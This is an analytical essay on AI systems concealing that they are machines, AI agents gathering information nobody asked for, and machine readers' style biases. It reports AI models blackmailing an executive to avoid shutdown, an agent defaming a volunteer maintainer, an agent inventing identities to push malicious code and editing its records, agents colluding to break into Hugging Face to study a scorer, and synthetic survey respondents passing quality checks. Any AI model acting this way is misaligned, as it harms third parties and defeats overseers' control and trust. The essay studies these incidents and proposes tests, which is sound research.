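Joseph Weizenbaum noticed in the 1960s that people would confide in a program without being fooled by it. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and surely knew it was only a program. Yet after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested setting up the system so that he could look through everyone's conversations later, people accused him of wanting to spy on their most intimate thoughts.

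These are anecdotes, and Weizenbaum did not report what his secretary typed. But in both cases people seem to have been comfortable telling the program things they did not want Weizenbaum to read.

Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested something similar in *It's Only a Computer* in 2014. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a spoken health-screening interview with an animated interviewer on a screen. The researchers told some participants that the interviewer was an AI system. They told the others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing the interviewer's questions from a recorded set.

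Software ran the interviewer in some sessions and a person did in others, regardless of what the participant had been told. This let the researchers separate the effect of believing that a person was listening from the effect of a person actually listening. They analysed 154 participants, 77 for each belief. Software ran 97 of those interviews and a person ran the other 57.

People who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of revealing things about themselves and scored lower on impression management, the effort to come across well. Whether a human or a computer was really in control affected only how usable they found the system. A news story from USC, the team's university, said that people had been more honest about their symptoms, even embarrassing ones, when they thought no human was observing. That goes a little beyond the questionnaires, which measured how people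 felt about disclosing, not how much they disclosed.

The experiment has other weaknesses. The researchers excluded more than a third of their recruits, some for technical reasons and others because they gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the interviewer. Removing these sceptics could have skewed the comparison, because people who accept what an experimenter tells them may differ from those who don't. Nobody in the study believed they were just chatting with another person. Both groups faced the same animated figure, so the experiment compares machines with and without somebody watching.

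This makes the study less direct evidence about passing for human, but helps explain its result. Gratch and colleagues distinguish the "mere presence" of another person from the "mere belief" that someone is judging one's answers in real time. They cite a survey method in which an interviewer asks the questions aloud and the respondent writes the answers and seals them in an envelope. People answer more honestly that way, even though they know someone will read the answers eventually. An earlier review by Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler found that people disclose more to computerised questionnaires than to traditional ones, especially about things that are illegal, unethical or stigmatised. Weisband and Kiesler thought one reason was an illusion of privacy.

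In Gratch and colleagues' experiment, some participants who thought they were alone with a computer actually had a person listening, and their answers about fear and impression management were no more guarded as a result. An operator can therefore gain from false beliefs about whether a person is present, whichever way people are mistaken.

Later findings are mostly similar. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, found that American service members back from Afghanistan reported more symptoms to an automated interviewer than on the official health form that goes on their military record. A second, larger sample showed a similar effect that was not statistically significant. The University of Otago (2021) describes a study in which almost 350 people considered 41 topics on which they might seek help. The more embarrassing they found a topic, such as having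 committed a crime, the more they preferred to discuss it with an avatar. The study recorded preferences, and people may behave differently when they actually need help.

Evidence from language models is less direct. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot collected a great deal of information from participants, none of whom had been led to believe they were talking to a person. We therefore can't tell whether it would have collected more by posing as one.

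The 2014 result may also be out of date, because it depended on people feeling that a computer was private. Someone who has since read about companies storing chats, training on them and selling advertisements may feel watched by any chatbot, and might feel safer talking to a sympathetic stranger.

### What concealment adds

The clearest advantage of passing for human is access to places that admit only people, as r/changemyview did, and to help from those who would help only a person. Harari retells a test from before GPT-4's release, in which the model asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA for it. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The experimenters had set the task, so the test isn't evidence that GPT-4 was pursuing a goal nobody had given it, but an honest answer might well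 have ended the conversation.

Machines labeled as AI are not always shut out, however. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes SU Sleuth, an account with a profile that said it was an AI, which checked the claims in YouTube videos and started debates about them in the comments. YouTube removed many of its first comments, and the researchers suspected either the links in them or the AI label. More comments stayed up when the researchers left out the links and waited several hours between posts. The profile still had the label, so the links and the pace were probably a bigger problem. Some viewers argued with the account or liked what it wrote, although one replied only "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis.

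Passing for human also lets a machine credibly claim experiences it has not had. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 65% of the Zurich comments appealed to personal experience and 75% to outside sources such as laws or research. A labelled machine could still cite a law, but if it claimed to have seen first-hand what happens in a domestic violence shelter, readers would know the claim was untrue.

Concealment probably damages trust most here, because it partly harms people who really have had those experiences and whom others now doubt. One commenter on Retraction Watch's story said that they change their mind online only when they sense a real person on the other side, and that they would become impossible to persuade if such accounts became common.

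It is harder to say whether concealment makes arguments more influential in general. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) found that a bot broadened the range of arguments even when it identified itself as AI. This doesn't show that the bot changed anyone's mind, but it suggests that people don't simply ignore a labelled machine. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that requiring disclosure would not be enough, since a system can still present itself as more authoritative than it is.

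Concealment helps much less with collecting information. Operators don't need it to read what people have already posted, and it makes no difference to what they can store or infer. It may even be a handicap on embarrassing subjects. An insurer that wanted to know how much its customers drink might do better with an openly artificial interviewer than with one posing as a nurse. Concealment did matter to CyberLover's buyers, because a woman who gives her phone number in a chatroom wants a person to call her, and few women would give it to something they knew was a program.

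The first view, that machines gather information for whoever runs them, therefore doesn't depend on machines passing for human. Passing for human lets an operator's machine reach more people and places, but a plain chatbot is enough for much of the other information gathering.

### Warned judges and unwarned people

Turing tests are a poor guide to how often people online are deceived, because the judge knows that a machine is present. *The Turing test isn't won by machines, it's lost by humans* compares the judge to the audience at a magic show, who expect a trick and don't revise their beliefs about gravity when the magician's assistant floats. A pickpocket uses some of the same techniques on people who don't know anything is happening. The essay proposes the name "blind Turing test" for this second situation.

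A little arithmetic shows how much the warning matters. Suppose that a certain oddity, say an unusually tidy paragraph, appears in 30% of machine-written messages and 10% of human ones. A judge in a three-party test knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine. Before reading anything, the judge gives each witness a 50% chance of being the machine. On seeing the oddity in one witness's message, and before comparing it with the other's, the judge should raise that witness's chance to

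(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 75%

Now suppose that someone on a forum thinks that 1% of the accounts are machines. The same oddity should raise the chance to only

(0.01 × 0.3) / (0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 3%

This reader could reasonably ignore a clue that the judge would find nearly conclusive. Readers who had learned to expect machines half the time would catch more of them, but a quarter of the messages they suspected because of this clue would come from real people. Dennett and Harari's worry about trust is partly that people will be mistaken for machines.

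The judge can also usually compare two witnesses, ask about anything, be as rude as necessary and focus only on identifying the machine. Someone discussing teachers' pay with a stranger has a subject to stick to, and would seem strange if they broke off to demand proof that the stranger was human. Unwarned people also learn little from one another, because if one of them finds out that an account is a machine, the next person it talks to may never hear of it.

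The Zurich draft reports that, in four months of posting, users who had not been warned never raised concerns that AI had written the researchers' comments. That is striking given the number of comments, but some readers may have had suspicions and said nothing.

Turing tests also measure only whether a judge can tell the machine from the human, while an operator gathering information cares about what people reveal. Weizenbaum's secretary knew ELIZA was a program and still wanted to be alone with it. Someone else might be completely fooled and say nothing of interest. We could therefore know exactly how many people a machine fools without knowing how much more they reveal because they are fooled.

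### An experiment that would settle it

A better test would run the same chatbot with and without a label and measure what people tell it. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) used this design for a simpler behaviour, giving awards to Reddit users. One account's profile read "I'm a bot, beep boop", while the other claimed to belong to a longtime fan of the site. The same automated procedure ran both accounts, so any difference in people's responses should come from how the accounts presented themselves.

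To study self-disclosure, researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot that introduces itself as an AI or to the same chatbot under a human name, with the same instructions and reply delay. They would need to ask about both ordinary and embarrassing matters, since the label may have opposite effects on the two. They could count the personal details people reveal and check their accuracy as Zhan and colleagues did.

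Some choices would matter a good deal:

- The analysis should include people who leave as soon as they see the label. If it covers only those who stay to talk, it will miss the advantage that concealment gives in access.
- It should also include people who don't believe the label. Gratch and colleagues' exclusions show how many participants a study can otherwise lose.
- The researchers should separately vary whether they say that a person will read the conversation later. Otherwise a difference between the two versions could reflect the fear of being read and not the label itself.

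The experiment would not need to be very large. If 50% of people disclosed a particular fact to one version and 60% disclosed it to the other, about 390 people in each group would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

Consent is the harder problem. Telling participants that they might meet a disguised machine would put them on guard, like judges in a Turing test, but telling them nothing would repeat what the Zurich researchers did. As a compromise, researchers could recruit people for a study of conversation, tell them beforehand that they will withhold some details until the end, and then explain everything and let them withdraw their data. These volunteers would still be more alert than people on an ordinary forum, so the study would probably underestimate what a disguised machine can do.

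## Whether present systems gather information for ends nobody gave them

Most of the chatbots and disguised accounts described so far collected what people had sent them to collect. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, AI agents, which use tools such as email or code to act over many steps, found or used information in ways that nobody had asked for. One case was a simulation, and the other three affected real people and companies.

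Each case has two possible explanations. The agent may have pursued its assigned task, or the score attached to the task, much further than its operator intended, or it may have pursued an unassigned goal, such as staying in operation. Similarly, a student who breaks into a teacher's office to learn how she marks an exam is still trying to pass it, but one who breaks into offices whatever the exam, and continues after it is over, has a goal other than passing.

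The victim may not care whether the system gathered the information because its task was poorly described or because it had a goal the operator didn't know about. The operator should care, because describing the task better would not reliably remove such a goal.

### The simulated blackmail

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of how 16 models from several developers behaved as assistants in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model managed a company's email. It read messages between employees which showed that an executive planned to shut it down later that day and was having an affair. The model could accept the shutdown, argue against it, or threaten to expose the affair.

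Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. According to the company's summary of the study, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models also sometimes helped with corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, took actions that could have led to a death. The same models would normally refuse harmful requests.

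According to the summary, the models did these things when they were "necessary to pursue their goals", but it doesn't specify where the goals came from. In the main version of the scenario, the researchers gave the model a goal, such as promoting American industry. They varied whether the company's plans conflicted with that goal and whether the company intended to replace the model. Either the conflict or the planned replacement was enough on its own to produce harmful behaviour in some models. When neither was present, the models almost never misbehaved.

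Harmful behaviour in response to a conflict alone looks like excessive pursuit of an assigned goal. The threat of replacement is a better test, because in one version the new model would have the same goal as the old one. A model pursuing only its assigned task should have had little reason to resist such a replacement. Blackmail in that version is therefore the best evidence in any of the four cases for an unassigned goal. It is not conclusive, because models learn from human writing, which contains many stories about threatened machines that fight back. A model could repeat that pattern without any lasting interest in its own survival.

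The usual criticism is that the scenario was contrived. The researchers put the threat and the secret close together and left the model few other ways to prevent the shutdown, so blackmail was an obvious next step. Anthropic acknowledged these limits and said it had not seen this behaviour in real use. One of its results counts against the idea that models blackmailed only because they recognised a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it stated that it was in a test. But the researchers did not control which runs fell into which group, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

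The study is weaker evidence about gathering information than about using it. The model didn't search for the affair, because the researchers had put it in the emails that the model had to read for its work. The study shows that a model can use a private message for a purpose that neither its writer nor the company intended. Passing for human played no part, because everyone in the fictional company knew the assistant was an AI.

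Developers have since replaced all five models named above, so the rates are weak evidence about the systems in use now. The 2026 incidents, which nobody staged to produce bad behaviour, involve newer systems.

### The attack on a volunteer

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the library, rejected it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the code was clearly AI-generated. He also noticed a row of crab and lobster emoji in the profile, which suggested that the account ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents.

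Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in any new code, and PC Gamer reports that this task was open only to human contributors. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he meant it for beginners. To help somebody learn from it, he had spent longer writing up the problem than fixing it would have taken.

The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, researched Shambaugh and published a 1,100-word post that attacked him and accused him of prejudice. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually when the commenters had followed a link to its post without reading his account or the original discussion. The agent's blog later carried an apology.

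Whose purpose this served depends on what the operator had told the agent to do, and for most of that we have only the operator's word. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that this person came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a social experiment. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator gave this account of the instructions:

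- The agent was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes.
- It was to blog often about its work, so that the operator could follow along without getting messages.
- When it reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking.
- After it reported the hostile reaction to its post about Shambaugh, the operator told it to "act more professional".

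The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. The denial includes the line "I did tell it what to say", but the rest of the passage suggests the operator left out a "not".

The agent also had a character file that described it as a "scientific programming God". The file contained instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and not let humans or other AIs bully it, but also not to be an asshole or leak private information. Nothing in it mentioned investigating or attacking anyone. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since people who want a model to behave badly usually need elaborate tricks to get around its safety training.

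Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person was pretending to be an AI at 5%. His best evidence is the account's activity record, which shows it working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and publishing the attack eight hours into that period. This makes it very likely that a program was doing the work, but it doesn't rule out a single message from the operator telling the program to retaliate.

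Others had doubts too. Gizmodo noticed that a post titled "Today's Topic", which looked like a template, had appeared on the agent's blog before the attack. The operator also left the agent running for six days afterward, which is hard to reconcile with the attack being an accident that the operator regretted.

If the operator's account is broadly true, a person set the goal of getting code accepted and the agent came up with the attack. Excessive pursuit of that goal only partly explains the attack, since an essay about a maintainer's prejudice is a poor way to win his approval, and this one failed. The character file explains the rest better, because the agent acted roughly as a touchy, opinionated programmer might after a rejection. It was arguably exaggerating a role that somebody had given it.

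It is less clear who wrote the lines about not standing down and championing free speech. OpenClaw lets an agent edit its own character file, and the operator did not know when those lines had entered it. If the operator wrote them, the attack was a careless person's fault. If the agent added them, it followed a rule that no person had given it, which would be much closer to an unassigned goal. An earlier version of the file could settle this, and Shambaugh had publicly asked whoever ran the agent for the file's history.

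Shambaugh refused the agent's code partly because he knew the agent was a machine. The code might have got a more favorable review under a convincing human name, though the maintainers later decided that the improvement was not worth accepting from anyone.

### False identities in a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious incident in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which agents based on seven models made 122 attempts to solve security challenges on simulated computer networks. To test the limits of what the agents could do, AISI gave them access to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse.

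In 10 of AISI's runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These rates are less informative than they look, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

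In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into real public software. It researched the software's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under another name. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents, and only narrowly.

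Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes the incident as one of a growing number of similar disclosures. According to Scientific American, AISI considered the incident the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to.

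The agent could use facts about the maintainers because the maintainers could approve or reject its code. The program in the earlier worked example had the same reason to ask an official whether he cared more about money or safety. AISI believes the agent did all this to complete its assigned task. The challenge was difficult, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. AISI also had not told the agents not to deceive people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told.

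The mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because the agent did the same thing in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended. This counts against the idea that agents break the rules only when they have no legitimate way to succeed. But it is weak evidence that the agent had a goal nobody gave it, since an agent may try several routes to the same end without knowing which will work. AISI doesn't describe the agent searching for information that would have been useless for the challenge. Excessive pursuit of the assigned task explains this case better than it explains the attack on Shambaugh.

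AISI was uncertain how far the agent understood that the people were real, according to the technical report Willison quotes. If the agent took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, it would have been deceiving him as part of a game. That would affect how worried we should be about its willingness to deceive people, but in either case AISI gave it the goal it was pursuing.

Passing for human mattered more here than in any of the other cases. The agent invented people because a maintainer is more likely to listen to several colleagues who seem to agree than to one unknown program. It still failed, probably because the maintainer could inspect both the code and the people recommending it. A judge in a Turing test has only the conversation to go on, but someone who can check a stranger's work has much less need to know whether the stranger is human.

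### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Earlier that month, a much larger group of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI owned the agents and was testing them. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions, including the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

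OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of security tasks. Each agent had to attack a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be attacked this way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

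The agents had solved the main problem within hours by working out how to produce the hidden data without attacking the targets. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had obtained the data improperly. They therefore aimed to find out how the scorer worked, and thought private data at Hugging Face might contain that information.

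The agents spent days trying to get around a check that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up. They broke into another company to learn more about it, though they could have earned full marks by handing in the data they already had. The information an agent seeks depends on what it believes would help, and its operator may not know what that is.

The investigators had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining, and tag each agent's apparent reason or reasons for joining.

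| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore whatever was available | 44 |
| Because another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

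These counts are rough because Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for this kind of analysis and did not have time to check the counts closely. That model also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. The investigators found that it often accepted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so it may have made the agents' reasons sound more sensible than they were. If it wrongly tagged even nine agents as interested in the scorer, finding a solution was the more common reason. But interest in the scorer would have been rare only if the model was wrong about a great many agents.

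Most of this fits excessive pursuit of a score very well. A passing mark in ExploitGym is a proxy objective, because OpenAI wanted to measure skill at security work and the agents tried to get the mark without doing the work. The instructions clearly limited them to the specified weakness, and many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. They also weighed what they might learn against what they could lose. One agent, close to finishing, had prepared a way to find out more about the scoring, but removed it before submitting its work because it put the chance that this would help at under 5% and the chance that it would spoil its own result at over 10%.

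The help that agents gave one another is harder to explain. Some agents ruined their own chances so that others could learn something, though a program that pursues only its own score has no reason to help another program raise a different one. One of them hesitated, wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining time, and then apparently decided to keep its promise. Many of these volunteers believed they would fail anyway and so had little to lose, but that doesn't explain why they chose to help.

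A researcher at OpenAI suggested to the investigators that the agents cooperated because their training had rewarded cooperation with other agents in some situations. If so, the agents applied a useful habit in a setting where nobody wanted it, which is much the way researchers expect unassigned goals to develop. But the agents mostly helped one another cheat on their assigned tasks, so even this behaviour, which the pursuit of a high score explains least well, was connected to the score.

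The attack also hints at what agents do when information stops being useful. One agent, which had assigned work to many of the others, hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs they had to attack. It sent others to look for a connection, and when they found none, it seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face. An agent that wanted access to the company for some other reason would presumably have kept trying. The evidence is weak, though, because the agent's record ends shortly afterwards and it may have run out of time.

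Passing for human had little to do with this incident. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They put far more effort into falsifying their own records, which they expected a machine to read. Some asked for access to private datasets on Hugging Face, and a few received it, possibly from owners who thought a person was asking. In other cases, the site blocked them as bots.

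### Changing the task

In the three real incidents, investigators could see what the agents looked for during only one kind of task. To tell whether a system is pursuing its assigned task too far or pursuing a goal nobody gave it, researchers would need to change only its task, keeping its surroundings and the information within reach the same.

Suppose an office assistant has access to ten years of a company's email. Researchers ask it to persuade the finance director to approve a budget in half of the runs, and to convert a list of dates into another format in the other half. Let s(i, t) be the share of runs in which the assistant looks for information i when given task t. For example, i might be the finance director's private worries, which would help with the budget but not with the dates.

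If the assistant pursues its tasks too hard, we should expect it to seek out information only when that information helps with the current task or with its score on that task. It will pry into the director's life to get the budget approved, but not while converting dates. If it has a goal nobody gave it, and the director's secrets would serve that goal, we should expect it to look for them during both tasks.

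Comparing two tasks could still mislead us, because some information, such as who can switch the assistant off, helps with almost any task. Searching for it during many different tasks therefore does not prove that the assistant has a goal nobody gave it. The researchers also need runs in which the information is useless. They could tell the assistant that nobody will switch it off until it has finished, or that another system will complete the work equally well. Anthropic's version with a like-minded successor did something similar.

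Other changes would help to separate the explanations:

| What the researchers change | If the system pursues its task or score too hard | If it has an unassigned goal |
|---|---|---|
| Give it a task that the information can't help with | It stops looking | It may keep looking |
| Tell it truthfully how they will score the task | It stops investigating the scorer | It continues any search that serves the other goal |
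| Make the task easy to finish within the rules | It looks for much less | It looks whenever it has the chance |
| Leave its access open after it has finished | It has no reason to look | It may use the extra time to look |

Even if the assistant kept searching regardless of the task, the search could be a habit left over from training. The researchers could check by blocking its usual way of finding the information and seeing whether it looked for another.

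The test would need many runs because the behaviour is uncommon. In AISI's exercise, agents went out of bounds in about 8% of runs. If a new task reduced that to 2%, researchers would need roughly 200 independent runs with each task to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A laboratory that can launch tens of thousands of agents at once could easily run that many. It would be harder to show that a system has no unassigned goal. Even if an agent never went out of bounds in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

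A greater problem is that the system might recognise the test. Researchers can't responsibly test agents on real people, so they would have to simulate the people and the internet. Claude Opus 4 behaved much better when it thought a scenario was a test. Comparing tasks within the same simulation should reduce this problem, since suspicion would probably affect both tasks similarly. It won't remove the problem, because a system that stops prying when it suspects a test would look equally innocent on every task.

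Investigators at METR have already asked for part of this, according to The Decoder. They want inquiries into such incidents to cover whether an agent would have done worse things under different circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Both questions lay outside the agreed scope of the Hugging Face investigation. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Wijk and colleagues also could not have run the test on that model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

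## Whether human purposes survive when machines read for people

If a machine sorts a manager's mail by something she doesn't care about, her purposes no longer determine which messages she sees. She may never notice, because she doesn't see what the software filtered out.

### Bias and agenda

Suppose a greengrocer's scale reads 20 grams too heavy. The scale has a bias, because it makes the same error whoever is buying and whoever gains. If the grocer presses on the scale with his thumb, he has an agenda, and what he does will depend on what he gains. He won't press when he is buying, he will stop while an inspector is watching, and if someone fits a guard over the scale, he may start overcharging at the till. The customer pays too much in either case, but recalibrating the scale only corrects the bias.

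A machine reader that favours a certain style of writing has a bias if it does so regardless of what that achieves, and an agenda if it does so or not depending on what that achieves. People who learn about a bias can exploit it, so a program with no agenda may end up serving the agenda of the people who understand it best.

### A taste for machine prose

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' choices depend on who wrote the descriptions they are given. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from a shopping site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five language models then wrote their own versions, using features GPT-4 had extracted from the original advertisement for each product, the full text without the abstract for each paper, and only the title and year for each film.

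The same five models then acted as assistants. Each received a human-written and a machine-written description of the same item and had to recommend a product, pick a paper for a literature review or choose a film to buy. The researchers showed every pair in both orders.

A preference for machine descriptions could mean that they were better. To check, the researchers asked 13 research assistants to make the same choices without knowing who or what had written each description. The assistants saw only the descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

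| Machine description written by | Items | People chose it | Models chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% |

For products, people usually preferred the human-written advertisement, while the models usually preferred the machine-written one. The gap is smaller for papers and disappears for film descriptions written by GPT-3.5. Only thirteen people took part, with six judging each kind of item. That is too few to establish what people in general prefer, and Laurito and colleagues call this part of the study preliminary. They also used a single prompt for each kind of choice, and developers have since replaced all the models.

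Some models also tended to choose whichever description came first. GPT-4 did so for 73% of its choices in one set of film comparisons. Reversing the order stops this habit from favouring either side, but it pulls the results towards 50%. Suppose a model takes the first description 80% of the time without regard to its content, and picks the machine description in 90% of the remaining cases. Its overall score would be

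0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58%

The models may therefore have favored machine-written text more strongly than the table suggests. This is hardly reassuring for someone relying on the assistant, since a choice based on an option's position is no closer to what she wanted.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the experiment to test whether each model favoured its own writing. He rebuilt the results from 21,828 recorded choices, then adjusted for how strongly the models overall favoured each writer's descriptions and how strongly each model favoured machine descriptions in general. After these adjustments, the estimated advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The experiment would almost certainly have detected a five-point advantage, but it could easily have missed a two-point one.

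A model that was trying to help itself should have favoured its own descriptions, and there is little sign of that. Both descriptions in each pair were also of the same product, so choosing the machine-written one didn't help any machine. The results don't require models to be loyal to AI systems as a group, though that is possible in principle. Żatuchin cites research by Wataoka and colleagues in which models gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, whoever had written it.

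The evidence therefore points to a bias. In a real market, the two advertisements would be for different products, so an assistant asked to find a good kettle would be choosing partly on the prose of the advertisement. That would serve neither the user nor any goal of the machine. It would help sellers who used a language model, and Laurito and colleagues worry that other sellers would have to pay for one to keep up. One of the researchers, Jan Kulveit, also led the work on gradual disempowerment, so the two papers are not independent warnings.

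### Two applicants and one model

The same bias could keep someone from getting a job. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 résumés posted on a résumé-building site before language models were in wide use. They removed each opening summary and had several models each write a new one from the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the original and chose the stronger, seeing only the two summaries because the rest of the résumé was identical.

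Xu and colleagues measure the preference as how often a model chose its own summary minus how often it chose the person's. After they adjusted for features of the writing such as length, tone and vocabulary, the gap for the larger models was between 67 and 82 percentage points. GPT-4o's gap of 82 points means that it chose its own summary about 91 times in 100. Eighteen people recruited through Prolific also judged some of the pairs. The three models tested this way still chose their own summaries where the human judges thought the person's was better.

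These comparisons can't establish the title's suggestion that models prefer themselves. A model choosing between its own summary and a person's might have liked any machine's summary just as much. Comparisons between different models' summaries gave mixed results. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, while GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's over its own by 39 points. When human judgements were the standard of quality, no model showed a statistically significant preference for itself. This fits Żatuchin's shared taste fairly well.

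The researchers simulated hiring in 24 occupations to see how the preference would affect a shortlist. In each run they entered five candidates twice each, once with the original summary and once with a summary by the model doing the screening. The model picked four of the ten entries for interview. A fair screener would pick two with each kind of summary on average, but candidates with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be picked, depending on the occupation. The gap was among the largest in sales and accounting.

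Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good accountants in a pool of ten applicants for four interviews. Ana and four others had the employer's model write their summaries, and Ben and the rest wrote their own. Without any preference between the two kinds of summary, each applicant has a 40% chance of an interview. At the top of the simulated range, Ana's chance rises to 49% and Ben's falls to 31%. At the bottom, hers is 44% and his is 36%. These figures treat "60% more likely" as a ratio. Elsewhere in the paper the phrase means a gap in percentage points, and if it does here too, Ben's chance is even lower.

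The difference grows over a job search. If Ben and Ana each apply for five such jobs, and the outcomes are independent, Ben has a 16% chance of getting no interviews and Ana has a 3% chance. But the outcomes probably wouldn't be independent if the employers all used the same model, because it may well rate Ben's summary poorly for the same reason each time, whereas five managers might disagree about it.

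Ben can close the gap by using the same model, but the employer will then have ten summaries in much the same style and less to tell the applicants apart by. If he uses a different company's model, he might do better or worse than Ana, since the results above are mixed.

Ana gains in this example, but nobody was trying to help her. The employer wanted a good accountant and used the summary as a rough proxy. The model chose partly by style, so it did not reliably select even the better summary. As far as the experiment shows, nobody intended this bias, which worked against both the employer's purpose and Ben's.

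Real screening may go better or worse than this. Employers usually give the model a job description and the whole résumé, and a clear difference in experience might outweigh a difference in style. On the other hand, when the researchers asked the models only to polish the applicant's summary instead of writing one from scratch, most still preferred the polished version.

The researchers also tried two remedies.

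| Screening model | Preference for its own summary | After an instruction to ignore who wrote it | After a vote with two small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 points | 61 | 30 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79 points | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 points | 60 | 29 |

The figures overstate the benefit of the vote, which looks like the better remedy. The two small models had little preference for their own writing, which could mean that they judged fairly or that they could hardly judge at all. If both had voted by tossing a coin, they would have outvoted the main model a quarter of the time and halved the effect of its preference. The shortlist would have been less biased, but the applicants on it would have been no stronger. An employer considering this method should first check whether the panel picks stronger applicants.

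### Surveys that machines answer

People run surveys to learn what other people think. Westwood (2025) built a program that answers them, described in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. The abstract, quoted in Kiwiblog's *AI and online panels* (2025), describes an "autonomous synthetic respondent" that passed the usual data quality checks 99.8% of the time. The checks included logic puzzles, instructions that careless people miss, and "reverse shibboleths", which are questions that a machine can answer but most people can't, so a correct answer gives the machine away.

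The program's aims came from the person running it. Euronews' *AI poses ‘existential threat’ to polling, mimicking human responses almost perfectly* (2025) quotes the paper's warning that AI respondents can "be trivially programmed to systematically bias online survey outcomes". Someone who wanted a politician to look popular could instruct thousands of them to express support, and the agenda would be that person's.

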